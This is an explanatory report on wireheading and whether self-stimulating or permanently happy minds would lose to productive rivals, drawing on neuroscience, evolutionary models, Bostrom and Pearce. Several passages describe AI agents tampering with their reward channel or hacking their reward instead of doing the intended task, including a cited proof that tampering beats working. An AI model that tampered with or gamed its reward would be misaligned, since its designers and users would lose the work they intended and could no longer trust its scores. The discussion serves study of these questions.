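# Whether wireheaded or permanently blissful minds would lose to productive competitors

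## What wireheading is and how selection could act on it

Wireheading is triggering one's own reward or pleasure directly instead of doing what normally earns it. The word comes from late-1960s science fiction in which characters run a current into the pleasure centres of their own brains. The idea goes back to 1950s experiments in which laboratory rats pressed a lever to do the same. Philosophers and computer scientists now use the word more loosely to cover some drug use, brain implants and software that interferes with its own score.

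People often argue that wireheaded minds could not last because they would neglect work, growth and reproduction, and minds that don't wirehead would replace them. If so, a very happy future may also be unstable. Whether the argument is right depends partly on how reward works inside a mind and partly on how kinds of mind spread or die out. People who disagree about wireheading are often thinking of different kinds of mind.

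### How reward works, and how to fake it

A reward signal is the internal quantity that a learning system, whether a brain or software, uses to strengthen behaviour. When a hungry animal finds fruit, the sugar on its tongue sets off the signal, and whatever the animal did just before becomes a little more likely next time. In an essay on wireheading, Tomasik (2014) explains that feeling and useful action came to go together because animals whose signals fired for food, warmth and mates left more descendants than animals whose signals fired for useless things. Evolution only had to shape what animals find rewarding, because learning reinforces the earlier steps that lead to the reward. Similarly, a crayfish that gets shocks in one part of its tank learns to avoid that part.

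The reward signal is electrical and chemical, so anything that produces the right impulses can trigger it, from artificial sweetener, which has a small effect, to drugs and electrodes, which have a large one. Tomasik calls wireheading maladaptive because an addict who cares more about the next dose than about food or sex is less likely to pass on genes. He also offers an explanation, which he calls speculative, for why wireheading may be rare among animals. He suggests that most don't know how to trigger their own reward signals, and that beliefs are hard to fake at will. An animal chased by a predator can't simply decide to believe it is somewhere pleasant. Where a drug is common in the environment, selection favours individuals that find it less rewarding.

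The same problem arises in software in a simpler form. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates the reward that a designer intends from the reward that the agent observes. In its running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, gaining a point for each diamond in the goal area and losing a point for each rock there. The agent can get a high score with no diamonds in the goal area if it can tamper with the program that computes the score, or feed that program false information about where the diamonds are.

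Reward hacking is scoring well on a reward measure without doing what its designers wanted to encourage. A call-centre worker who earns a bonus for each complaint she closes, and closes them unsolved, is hacking her reward. If she instead edits the tally in the company's database, she is engaged in reward tampering, the kind of reward hacking in which an agent alters the reward channel or its inputs. Reward tampering is wireheading in an artificial agent. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering as related to but distinct from reward hacking, while Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, class wireheading as a subset of it, as this report does. They add that the remedies differ. A better measure would stop the worker from closing complaints unsolved, but she could still edit the tally unless it were protected from changes.

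Africa and Ting also prove that, under certain assumptions, tampering always beats working. They assume that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, that honest work earns at most some amount *r* below 1, and that tampering earns exactly 1 every time. An agent that works for one step instead of tampering then loses at least 1 − *r*, however much weight it gives to the future, because work cannot lead to a better future than tampering forever. The proof is sound, but it also assumes that the agent can tamper in every state. This assumption can fail, because bodies starve and owners switch programs off. If the agent can lose the ability to tamper, work that protects that ability may be worthwhile even by the agent's own reckoning. Much of the dispute about wireheads and competition depends on how much such work there is.

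### Valence, wanting and liking

Valence is how good or bad a state is for the mind in it. A toothache has negative valence, and a warm bath usually has positive valence. Valence and reward signals don't always go together, since a chess program can learn from a score that presumably feels like nothing. When the only evidence is behavioural, the more careful term is functional valence, which means that the state steers behaviour as a good or bad feeling would, whether or not anything is felt.

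Reward also has two parts that people rarely distinguish in ordinary speech. Wanting is the drive to pursue something, and liking is the pleasure of having it. Someone still scrolling through a phone an hour after it stopped being fun is wanting without much liking. The first evidence that one can occur without the other came from rats. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments that destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the brain regions that drive pursuit. The rats never ate, drank or sought any reward of their own accord, yet they licked their lips as much as normal rats when experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths. In other experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made animals pursue food harder but show no more sign of enjoying it. Strictly speaking, lip-licking is functional valence, but people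 report something similar. Parkinson's patients short of dopamine rate milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they are apathetic about getting one. The psychologist who describes this research in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* had believed until the late 1980s that wanting and liking were two aspects of the same thing.

Rolls's theory does not separate wanting from liking so cleanly. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he proposes that genes specify certain things as rewards, which produces both the effort to get them and the feeling on getting them. A gene that made food pleasant without moving the animal to seek it would be useless. The theory explains well why wanting and liking normally occur together, but it does not explain away the evidence from rats that the two can separate. That evidence matters more for a designed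 mind, because it suggests that an engineer could in principle increase one without the other. Pleasure would then make only some designed minds idle.

The hedonic baseline is the level of valence a mind returns to when nothing special happens. Good and bad events push people away from it for a while, but according to the essay *Wireheading Done Right*, negative feedback inside the brain usually brings them back. The baseline differs from person to person, and twin studies suggest that genes account for part of the difference.

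### Three minds that the debate confuses

A wirehead is a mind that stimulates its own reward system directly, so its feelings don't depend on its surroundings. If its roof leaks, it feels no different unless the water damages whatever delivers the reward. The common argument is that such minds would lose to productive competitors. HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), a talk by the philosopher David Pearce, who wants biotechnology to abolish suffering, concedes this about wireheads. Pearce says that direct stimulation destroys sensitivity to the surroundings and that wireheads do not want to raise "baby wireheads", so selection would work against the practice.

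A mind with a high hedonic baseline, by contrast, would still fix the leak, because the leak makes it somewhat less cheerful and that drop is enough to prompt action. Pearce argues that an intelligent response needs differences between better and worse, and that the absolute level does not matter. A scale that runs from good to superb can carry as much information as one that runs from agony to joy. His example is the small group of people whom psychiatrists call hyperthymic, who are exceedingly happy nearly all the time, though happier on some days than on others. He describes them as energetic and productive. In a later essay, *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, Pearce (2026) complains that critics keep confusing this proposal with the lever-pressing rat, the drugged citizens of *Brave New World* and, lately, the AI that hacks its reward.

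A mind that is satisfied only by real achievements has a world-directed goal, which is a goal about how things are outside the agent rather than about the signal it receives. If it wants a dry house, a false belief that the house is dry won't satisfy it. Tomasik traces the difference to when an agent scores its plans. Suppose an agent considers the plan "rewrite my code so that it always reports the highest reward". If it scores the plan by the report it will get afterwards, the plan gets the highest possible score. If it scores the plan beforehand, by its current goals, it foresees that it would stop working for them and rejects the plan. He gives the example of a parent who counts her own happiness at full weight and that of each of her two children at half. A machine that supplied a perfect illusion of family bliss would satisfy only the part of her goal that concerns herself.

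Real minds can mix these traits. A cheerful engineer may care a great deal about her bridges and also drink too much. But a high baseline mood alone does not show whether a mind would press a reward button if it had one, so proof that button-pressers lose would not show that the cheerful engineer would lose.

### What selection needs

The geneticist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in these differences. Any population that meets all three will evolve, and Lewontin stressed that little else is required. Inheritance can be genetic or cultural, and resources need not be scarce. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, its share of the population still rises.

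Selection can act on wireheading only if minds differ in their tendency to wirehead, the tendency passes to their children, imitators or copies, and it affects how fast they grow. If wireheads pay others to do their work and grow just as fast as non-wireheads, selection favors neither group. Fitness here means the rate at which a type of mind grows in number or resources compared with other types.

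A type can lose relatively, by surviving with an ever smaller share of all resources, or absolutely, by dying out. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and one grows at 3 per cent a year while the other, which is more given to enjoyment, grows at 2 per cent. After about 70 years the slower group has half as much as the faster one. After 500 years it has less than 1 per cent of the total, though it is about 20,000 times richer than when it began. People often treat arguments for one kind of loss as arguments for the other.

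Average growth can also mislead when all members of a type face the same risks. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use a model with two possible actions, only one of which succeeds in any generation. If action A succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and individuals who take the successful action have two offspring each while the others have none, a lineage in which everyone takes A has the most offspring on average but dies out the first time A fails. A lineage in which 80 per cent take A and 20 per cent take the other action grows fastest in the long run, at about 21 per cent a generation. Long-run fitness therefore depends on growth compounded through bad times as well as good, so a mind that does very well until its first emergency is less fit than its record suggests.

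### From genes to copied software

Genetic selection acts over generations, but it can take only a few. Lewontin cites an evening-primrose gene whose pollen loses 2.7 to 1 to pollen carrying a rival gene, which would make the gene ten times rarer in little more than two generations. In people, two generations take half a century, and few traits are such a large disadvantage.

Culture evolves faster than bodies do. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) found that human technologies changed faster than animal bodies, even after allowing for generation length. Firms also turn over faster than people. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) followed more than 25,000 listed North American companies from 1950 to 2009 and found that half of any group disappeared within about a decade, regardless of sector or age. This turnover indicates how quickly selection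 among firms could act, but selection also requires the habits of successful firms to spread, through growth or imitation.

Copied software can do all this in an afternoon. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty copies of one language model answer arithmetic questions for money. The copies differed only in their standing instructions. Bankrupt agents left the market, and agents with reworded versions of successful instructions replaced them. Where wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in 25 rounds. Where only the length of the output cost money, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent, and in eight of ten runs all the final agents descended from a single founder. The agents never learned the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory. Accuracy also drifted upwards in a control market that removed agents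 at random, so rewording alone may explain some of the rise, but it cannot explain the fall.

In the second market, wrong answers earned exactly as much as right ones. Accuracy still disappeared because selection favored short answers, which tend to be wrong in this model. Selection might likewise remove or preserve pleasure in a population of minds indirectly, depending on which profitable traits accompany it.

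Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, argue that AI systems already meet the conditions for selection because they replicate when people deploy them, vary through training and compete for computing power, none of which requires an intention to reproduce. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) similarly compares fine-tuning from an earlier model to inheritance and benchmark scores to selection pressure. For now, humans decide which systems get computing power and therefore which lineages grow, as *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out.

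Software can also pass on what it has learned and redesign itself, whereas genetic evolution depends on chance mutations. In Lo and Zhao's model comparing these routes, selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best type starts out rare. Inherited learning removes this delay, and deliberate search among variants is faster still. But when the search follows a faulty measure of success, more searching leads the lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner, and real-world results may be slow to correct it. A self-improving lineage could therefore spend a long time improving a misleading measure of its own success before competition stopped it.

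### Four positions

- Self-stimulating minds lose, because pleasure on tap removes the reason to work and reproduce; this is one form of the fear that Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, expressed about unchecked evolution, that it could eliminate the kinds of being we care about.
- Lasting pleasure can leave work intact, if designers raise the hedonic baseline and keep the differences that guide action.
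- A far-sighted wirehead would still compete hard, because its future pleasure depends on power, repairs and safety from rivals.
- Capable minds with world-directed goals would not wirehead in the first place, since by their present goals it would be a disaster.

Several of these could be true together, as they concern different minds. They differ on factual questions, such as whether more liking weakens wanting in brains or in software, how far ahead a wirehead plans, how much work it takes to secure its reward button, and whether training produces minds that care about the world or about the reward signal. A happy, industrious mind might still lose to one that is industrious without being happy, if positive valence uses energy or attention. Slow growth is fatal only where the fast growers can take what the slow ones have, which depends on property and law as much as on psychology.

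## The case that self-stimulating minds lose

In its strongest form, the argument that self-stimulating minds lose has four premises:

1. A mind that can trigger its own reward directly does less of the useful work that the reward used to prompt.
2. That work would have bought growth, in the form of offspring, copies, wealth or power.
3. The tendency to self-stimulate passes to offspring, imitators or copies.
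4. Nothing shields the less productive, so no law, subsidy or monopoly makes up what they lose.

If all four hold, self-stimulators end up with a share of resources close to zero, provided that a few minds without the habit exist at the start, even if they are very rare. The argument still applies if nearly everyone would press a reward button when offered one, because it concerns the descendants of those who would not.

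Africa and Ting's proof that tampering beats working supports the first premise, but only for agents that can always tamper. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) also supports it. In that paper, trained agents relieved their own simulated needs and left their task unsolved, even though solving it would have earned more reward.

The novelist Larry Niven made most of this argument in 1969. In one story, a detective investigates the death of a friend who apparently starved while a current ran into the pleasure centre of his brain. Elsewhere in the same fictional future, wireheading is so easy and addictive that it gradually removes people without self-control from the human population. The survivors can resist the wire but still enjoy ordinary pleasures such as food.

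### Bostrom's hobbyists

In a 2004 paper, Bostrom asks whether evolution might also remove ordinary enjoyment, and he describes two ways it could.

In the scenario he calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", people upload themselves by running detailed scans of their brains as software. The uploads then buy modules to replace skills they once had, starting with arithmetic and language and eventually including an executive module to run their lives. Modules built to a common standard work together better and earn more. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking, like people who knit their own cardigans, are less efficient, and rivals gradually displace them. The result could be a rich, technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious.

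In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers may stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. People enjoy jokes, dancing, friendship and sport because such tastes helped their ancestors to reproduce, and Bostrom sees no reason to be confident that they will keep helping. The fittest worker of the future might do nothing but repetitive labour aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Bostrom uses both outcomes to challenge the belief that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good, and does not predict either.

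People have plenty of fun now and have not died out, which seems to count against this argument. Bostrom answers that human nature is in an evolutionary disequilibrium, in which our desires suit an earlier world and selection has not yet caught up. For example, a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but very few men do. Selection on people is also slow, since a couple can have about one child a year and the child takes about fifteen years to mature.

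Uploads would remove that delay because a copy is an adult from the start. Their population might double in days or less, which is faster than any economy grows. Unchecked copying is exponential, whereas even a civilisation that spread in all directions at the speed of light would, by Bostrom's reckoning, gain resources only in proportion to the square of the time elapsed. Average income has risen for two centuries because output grew faster than population. With free copying, population would grow faster than output, and income would fall until uploads could barely afford to run. An upload that spent an hour a day dancing instead of working might then be unable to pay for its electricity.

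Bostrom considers whether fun such as dancing and joking might still survive because it signals health, wit or wealth in a way that is hard to fake, as a peacock's tail does. He doubts it. Much display serves sexual selection, and uploads need not reproduce sexually. Having an auditor inspect a mind directly would also use fewer resources than a display. And some displays have no value in themselves, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth. Signalling would help wireheads even less than dancers, because pleasure that nobody else can see cannot serve as a signal.

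The paper also distinguishes two senses of being outcompeted, absolute and relative. In the relative sense, the losers might survive indefinitely, perhaps without shrinking in number. Bostrom questions whether they could forever keep stronger competitors from taking their property. Even if they could, he would consider the outcome a disaster, because the winners would use up space and matter that could have supported more worthwhile lives.

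He adds that the effects could arrive before the competition does, because a state that expects to fall behind if it protects leisure may cut leisure now. Partly for this reason, he concludes that only a single worldwide authority could keep evolution in check.

The losers in Bostrom's paper are "eudaemonic agents", by which he means agents that have kept consciousness and hobbies. The paper never mentions wireheads, and in its scenarios a blissful mind could be on the winning side. Suppose an employer rewired its uploads to feel delight whenever that eighth decimal improved. They would have no hobbies and no rest, but they might enjoy every minute. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom, 2017), an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, considers whether a typical hard-working emulation would suffer or enjoy its work. Bostrom warns readers against answering by imagining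 how they would feel in its place.

### From hobbies to reward buttons

Tomasik extends the argument from hobbies to wireheading. He credits a friend with the observation that society as a whole is drifting towards wireheading through junk food, films, video games and sex with birth control. These all satisfy desires that once served survival but no longer do. He writes that many human values are now like wireheading, in that they leave humans less well adapted than a hypothetical rival species without them. He takes this to be the point of Bostrom's paper.

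Calling a hobby such as video games wireheading uses the word loosely. Someone who enjoys a video game still has to play it well to get the pleasure, whereas a wirehead in the strict sense gets the pleasure whatever she does. In one respect, the strict sense strengthens the case that self-stimulating minds lose, because a pleasure button can replace every other source of reward at once. But it also weakens the case, because the button may take far fewer resources to run than a hobby.

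Tomasik argues that literal wireheading is maladaptive because a mind that can fake its reward will seek more fake reward instead of acting effectively in the world. He expects learning agents to do this unless boredom or some other form of diminishing returns makes them lose interest. Evolution made animals lose interest in food as they eat, because a tenth meal improves their prospects less than the first. Without such a limit, he argues, a learning agent could exploit one source of reward until it died of exhaustion or thirst. He gives the example of a light-seeking robot that finds a bulb and stays pressed against it forever.

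He also reports asking the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in February 2014 whether AIs were likely to wirehead. Schmidhuber replied that the ones that didn't would be the ones to survive. This is the selection argument, and it leaves open how many would wirehead. Even if 999 designs in a thousand did, the remaining one could still take over everything, given enough time and no protection for the others.

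*Wireheading Done Right*, by the consciousness researcher Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, makes the fullest case about wireheads themselves. He fears competition from "pure replicators", minds that don't care how they or anyone else feel and put all their energy into surviving and multiplying. They have an edge because they put no energy into making the world better. He writes that competition in such a world would abolish smiling if smiling used up energy and attention without raising output. He expects crude wireheading to disappear under this competition unless it also confers marketable skills.

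Gómez-Emilsson argues that a wirehead loses because intense excitement narrows her sense of who she is to the present moment. Someone who can picture herself in 2059 saves for retirement, but on methamphetamine she may not see past the next few hours. She may still be very energetic, but she stops investing, and growth depends on investment. The mechanism is plausible for stimulants, although Gómez-Emilsson bases it on general reasoning rather than an experiment. He also thinks that relaxed pleasure may have the opposite effect and lengthen a person's horizon. In *The Universal Plot* (2017), he returns to the contest between consciousness and pure replicators and argues that it may not be too late to prevent the replicators from taking over.

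### How selection corrects a fooled reward

The essayist Gwern explains in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* why evolution would build minds that can fake their own rewards if wireheading is so damaging. He argues that many systems learn in two loops. The outer loop is slow and wasteful but measures what counts, such as death, bankruptcy or the number of surviving offspring. The inner loop learns faster and more efficiently, but it relies on a stand-in, such as pleasure or a sales target, which can be wrong.

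A mind needs the inner loop because the outer one gives so little information. If a business owner's only feedback were whether her firm went bankrupt, she would learn one fact after years of hiring, pricing and advertising, and would have to judge millions of decisions by it. She can learn much more, and much sooner, from sales figures, but a manager can inflate sales while the firm loses money. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly describes instinctive values as an organism's inner representation of the demands of natural selection, and adds that selection weeds out organisms whose values systematically mislead them.

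Gwern's clearest example is a population of 30 software agents that learned to play capture the flag in the video game *Quake*. During each match, an agent learned from points it received for events such as capturing a flag. But an agent could collect points on its own while its team lost, so after each set of matches the researchers replaced weak agents with altered copies of winning ones. The copies inherited the winners' internal reward settings. Agents whose reward settings led them to lose were not copied, no matter how many points they collected.

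Gwern argues that pain brings some of the outer loop's discipline into a single life, and that it can do so only because its owner can't switch it off. He describes an attempt to build gloves and socks that warned of dangerous heat or pressure, for people who had lost feeling in their hands and feet to leprosy or diabetes. The wearers ignored the warnings. When the engineers added electric shocks, some wearers turned the device off, did the dangerous thing and turned it on again. A mind with full control of its reward could turn off all its warnings in the same way. Gwern imagines a creature that enjoys running across burning sand because it expects to find water on the far side. If it is wrong about the water, it will feel nothing that makes it stop.

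Gwern relies on the Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, which divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts. One depends on how strongly the trait correlates with reproductive success, and the other on how much the trait changes from parent to offspring. Selection against wireheading is therefore weak if survival depends mainly on luck or subsidies, or if offspring don't resemble their parents.

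Gwern points out that large differences in efficiency between firms persist for decades, because a good firm cannot clone itself and its spin-offs often lack whatever made it good. A company that serves its own internal measures can therefore last a long time, as Sears did, taking decades to fail. Software copies exactly, so he expects firms to evolve much faster as they come to consist of software. If that is right, the argument that wireheads lose to competitors is weaker for today's institutions than for the uploads and AI systems that might follow them.

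### How fast the share shrinks

A simple model gives the rate at which a self-stimulating lineage falls behind its rivals. Suppose that a lineage's resources grow at a rate *g* if it reinvests everything it can, and that a self-stimulating lineage diverts a share *c* of that investment to pleasure. It then grows at (1 − *c*)*g*. The ratio of its resources to those of a rival that diverts nothing is multiplied by *e*^(−*gct*) over *t* years, so it halves every ln 2 / (*gc*) years.

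| Share diverted to pleasure | Odds halve every (at 10% growth) | Odds halve every (at 3% growth) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never |
| 0.1% | 6,931 years | 23,105 years |
| 5% | 139 years | 462 years |
| 50% | 14 years | 46 years |
| 100% | 7 years | 23 years |

In a simple example, two lineages start with equal wealth, and one reinvests everything and grows at 10 per cent a year. If the other diverts 5 per cent of its reinvestment to self-stimulation, it has a third of their combined wealth after 139 years and a fifth after 277. If it diverts half, it has about a thousandth after 139 years, though by then it is also about a thousand times richer than when it began.

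The halving time equals the rival's doubling time divided by *c*. If the rivals of Bostrom's pleasure-loving uploads double every ten days, a 5 per cent habit halves the uploads' odds every 200 days. Even if the uploads began with a million times their rivals' resources, the two groups would be level in about eleven years, assuming growth could continue that long.

When *c* is zero, the odds stay constant. Selection in this model depends on how much pleasure reduces productivity, regardless of its intensity, so permanent ecstasy would be no disadvantage if it left productivity unchanged. If pleasure made its owner more productive, *c* would be negative and the blissful lineage would grow relative to its rival. In practice, the outcome depends on the difference between the two lineages. A rival who watches television in the evenings also diverts resources, and a wirehead whose implant replaced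 an expensive sailing habit might divert less. The premise that direct reward displaces useful work is therefore a claim about two particular ways of life and needs evidence about both.

The model produces extinction only if it also includes upkeep. Suppose a lineage earns 15 per cent a year on its resources and must spend 5 points of that on repairs, food or electricity. It grows at 10 per cent a year if it spends nothing on pleasure, and stays the same size if it spends two-thirds of its gross earnings that way. If it spends four-fifths, it shrinks by 2 per cent a year and halves about every 35 years. If upkeep rises, a lineage that was only falling behind its competitors can start to shrink, even if it spends the same share of its earnings on pleasure.

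Wireheads also persist if the productive lineage keeps supplying new ones. Suppose that wireheads never return to work, that their disadvantage *gc* is 0.5 percentage points a year, and that each year 0.1 per cent of the productive lineage's resources pass to members who take up the habit. The wireheads' share then settles at 0.1 divided by 0.5, or a fifth of the total. With a 50 per cent habit it settles at 2 per cent. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the premise about inheritance. If temptation comes mainly from the environment, selection limits the wireheads' share but never eliminates them.

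Losses can also be much more abrupt than these. In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage whose members all act alike can die out at its first failure. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI lineages whose copies inherit a way of settling conflicts between their assigned task and a rule of conduct. The paper is about conduct, not pleasure, but its reasoning also applies to wireheading. If every copy of a system pressed its reward button in a year when users kept only systems that worked, the lineage would end that year, however well it had done before.

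The formula is least informative about a world that has stopped growing. As *g* approaches zero, diverting investment sacrifices almost no growth, and wireheads could keep their share as long as they could pay their upkeep and hold on to their property. Their rivals could then expand only by taking what the wireheads had, so whether the wireheads lost would depend on the fourth premise, that nothing protects the less productive.

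### Where the other views disagree

Pearce denies that pleasure must displace work. He concedes that it does for minds stimulated by electrodes, but not for minds with a raised hedonic baseline, and in *Wirehead Hedonism* he adds that drugs which boost dopamine tend to increase exploration and willpower. He agrees that in the ancestral environment happy, unanxious creatures tended to leave fewer offspring or get eaten. But he expects future parents to choose their children's genes deliberately, under social regulation, so that selection would no longer be blind and kindness or happiness could become an advantage. This challenges the premise that nothing protects the less productive. The challenge holds only if the regulation covers everyone who can reproduce, including people who would prefer ruthless children.

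People who expect a far-sighted wirehead to compete also reject the premise that direct reward displaces work. They can accept that the wirehead cares only about its reward, because securing that reward takes work.

The view that capable minds would have world-directed goals is compatible with all four premises. If it is right, the argument is sound but applies to almost no minds, because such minds would refuse the button and selection would have little to act on. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, distinguishes reinforcement-learning agents from other kinds. Ring and Orseau had shown in 2011 that reinforcement-learning agents would choose to use a delusion box, a device that lets an agent choose what it observes. Hibbard accepts this as a precise counterpart of the rat and its lever, but notes that the comparison cannot be as exact for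 other agents because they have no reward signal.

People who trust savings, property law or treaties to protect wireheads reject the fourth premise but can accept the other three. A wirehead with a secure income can fall behind its competitors indefinitely and still have enough to live on.

*The Selfish Machine* questions how far natural selection applies to AI. It responds to Dan Hendrycks, who argues that competition will give AI systems drives typical of evolved creatures, such as self-preservation and accumulating resources. The paper replies that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it, and that AI development is closer to domestication. This does not obviously help wireheads, because an owner who wants work done will discard an idle system sooner than natural selection would eliminate it. But an owner who wants a contented companion may keep the system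 and order more like it.

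## The case that lasting pleasure can be made compatible with work

People who think lasting pleasure can survive competition accept much of the case against wireheads. Pearce agrees that wireheads would not raise more wireheads. He makes the same point against antinatalists, who think it is wrong to have children and so leave the next generation to people who disagree. Gómez-Emilsson expects minds that chase one kind of pleasure without safeguards to disappear. Both men attribute these failures to how the pleasure is designed, and each proposes a design he thinks would work better.

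### Moving the whole scale up

Pearce calls his design "gradients of well-being". In *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce*, a question-and-answer session on an online philosophy forum, he uses a schematic scale on which human feeling ranges from −10 to +10 and most people's hedonic baseline is close to zero. He imagines descendants whose feelings range from +70 to +100. Their worst day would feel far better than anyone's best day now, but still worse than their other days.

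In the leaking roof example, an ordinary owner who drops from +2 to −5 when water comes through the ceiling has seven points to gain by fixing the roof, and so does an owner who drops from +85 to +78. If effort depends on the difference, both will fix it, whereas a wirehead fixed at +100 has no reason to. Under certain conditions, adding the same amount to every reward also leaves a software agent's best choices unchanged. In replies to Pfhorrest, Olivier5 and other forum members, Pearce says that he always wants to beat his chess program and always loses, but that losing makes him suffer only when his mood is already dark.

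Injury is a harder case, because pain makes people react at once. Pearce (1995), in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, suggests rerouting the nerves that report damage to neurons that produce less pleasure than their neighbours. A child with such nerves would avoid a hot stove because touching it felt less pleasant than leaving it alone. Alternatively, implants could detect damage without feeling anything, as robots do. Nobody has tried either method. It is discouraging that patients ignored the warning gloves, but the gloves did not reduce anyone's pleasure, so their failure doesn't show whether a drop in pleasure from +95 to +72 would make someone pull a hand away.

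One objection is that a happier mind would have a narrower range of feelings to guide its choices. On Pearce's numbers the new range is wider, at thirty points instead of twenty, but the objection matters if brains have a ceiling. Suppose a brain can't exceed +10 and engineers can only raise the floor, from -10 to +7. If random changes in mood blur any difference smaller than half a point, the old scale has about forty distinguishable levels and the new one has six. Pearce replies in BLTC's *The Reproductive Revolution* (2008), a talk he gave in Zagreb, that even the difference between "wonderful" and "not-quite-as-wonderful" can guide action, much as some people in chronic pain are guided by differences between bad and worse. Such a mind could therefore act sensibly, but it might still choose slightly less well than its rivals, and that small disadvantage would compound over time.

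Pearce's best evidence is that very happy people already exist. His favourite example is the futurist Anders Sandberg, who describes his own hedonic baseline as "ridiculously high" and whom Pearce considers both productive and socially responsible. In Pearce and Joy's 2025 interview, *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On*, he adds Jo Cameron, whom he describes as a rare genetic outlier, and says scientists should study people like her for non-obvious pitfalls. These cases show that a high baseline and hard work can go together, but not how often they do, since Pearce chose people who were doing well. Even the happiest of them is also presumably nowhere near a hedonic level of +70.

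### Whether pleasure brings drive

Pearce also claims that some kinds of pleasure make people work harder. Dopamine-driven euphoria, he writes, strengthens motivation and widens the range of activities that seem worth doing. He observes that the happiest people tend to be the most motivated, while depressed people often lack motivation. He concludes that only certain types of pleasure, rather than intense pleasure in general, interfere with looking after oneself. In answer to the worry that happy descendants would be too contented to reproduce, he expects them to want more sex. With contraception, however, more sex need not mean more children.

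The link between feeling good and having energy varies from person to person. Gómez-Emilsson cites a 2007 study by Peter Kuppens in which about 30 per cent of people felt good mainly when they were energetic, another 30 per cent felt good mainly when they were calm, and the rest showed no pattern. A general rise in happiness might therefore make some people more active and others more inclined to rest.

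A bigger difficulty is that dopamine mainly produces wanting, while liking depends more on the brain's own opioids. Pearce himself describes the opioid kind as "emotionally self-sufficient bliss", which suggests that it would do little to motivate work. Raising dopamine can instead fix wanting on one object. He reports that rats with unlimited heroin still eat and sleep, whereas rats with unlimited cocaine do almost nothing but press the lever and die within a month. Even if such drugs encourage exploration outside the cage, as he maintains, a designer would have to raise liking, keep wanting strong and stop it from settling on a single object.

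In his 2026 revision of the wireheading essay, Pearce accepts that his design could go wrong. A genetic change that raised liking but removed wanting would produce a creature that felt good and did nothing, which he agrees would be wireheading in the bad sense. The evidence that wanting and liking can separate therefore makes both his design and this failure more plausible.

Pearce gives a historical example of a lasting rise in mood. In the early 1950s, doctors at an American sanatorium gave tuberculosis patients the drug iproniazid, and after a few weeks many became exceptionally happy. He says most had not been depressed beforehand and did not need increasing doses to keep the effect. Nobody measured how much work they did, so the episode supports his claim about lasting pleasure but not his claim about drive.

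### How chosen genes would change selection

Pearce argues that parents' genetic choices will take over from natural selection. No single gene causes depression or anxiety, but many variants make them slightly more likely, and he doubts that many parents would pick those variants on purpose. In informal polls over the years, he asked people how happy a temperament they would want for a future child, on a ten-point scale. Most said 8 or 9, and a surprising number said 10. He adds that happy children are more fun to raise and that ambitious parents would expect them to do well. As the average mood rose, what one generation considered normal would look like an illness to the next. This could happen through billions of private decisions, without any global programme.

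Pearce's argument relies on the part of the Price equation that measures change from parent to child. Suppose that happier people have slightly fewer children, which lowers the population's average baseline by 0.1 points a generation, while parents choose children who are on average 0.5 points happier than themselves. The average then rises by 0.4 points a generation, even though selection is working against happiness. This is a good reply to the claim that selection must eliminate every trait that reduces fertility. But parents who don't choose happier children contribute nothing to the rise, and if their families grow faster, the average will eventually fall.

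Pearce raises this objection himself, saying that teenagers will go on having unplanned babies and that billions of people may reject the technology for religious reasons or out of habit. His answer depends on a cure for ageing. If hardly anyone dies, the planet fills up, whether it can hold 15 billion or 150 billion people, and governments have to ration births. Births then become rare and carefully planned, and he thinks it unlikely that superhappy people would choose to create someone prone to misery.

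If births are rationed and most people refrain from having children, a tendency to cheat and have them anyway could spread fast. In the wireheading essay, Pearce predicts that benevolence will be stable against such defectors once it helps people reproduce. In the BLTC talk, he concedes that cheating might be highly adaptive, at least in the short run, and that it would probably lead to ever greater state control over reproduction. On this account, enforcement protects the happy population, and an authority able to enforce birth limits could protect many other kinds of mind too.

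The argument also applies only to biological humans. Pearce assumes that people will not upload themselves, because he believes digital computers cannot support unified conscious minds. If he is wrong, Bostrom's uploads could make thousands of copies of themselves before a single designer baby had grown up. Even for biological humans, Pearce told Joy in 2025, the reproductive revolution has stalled since the scandal over the first gene-edited babies in China. He now expects suffering to last at least several more centuries.

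### Wireheading done right

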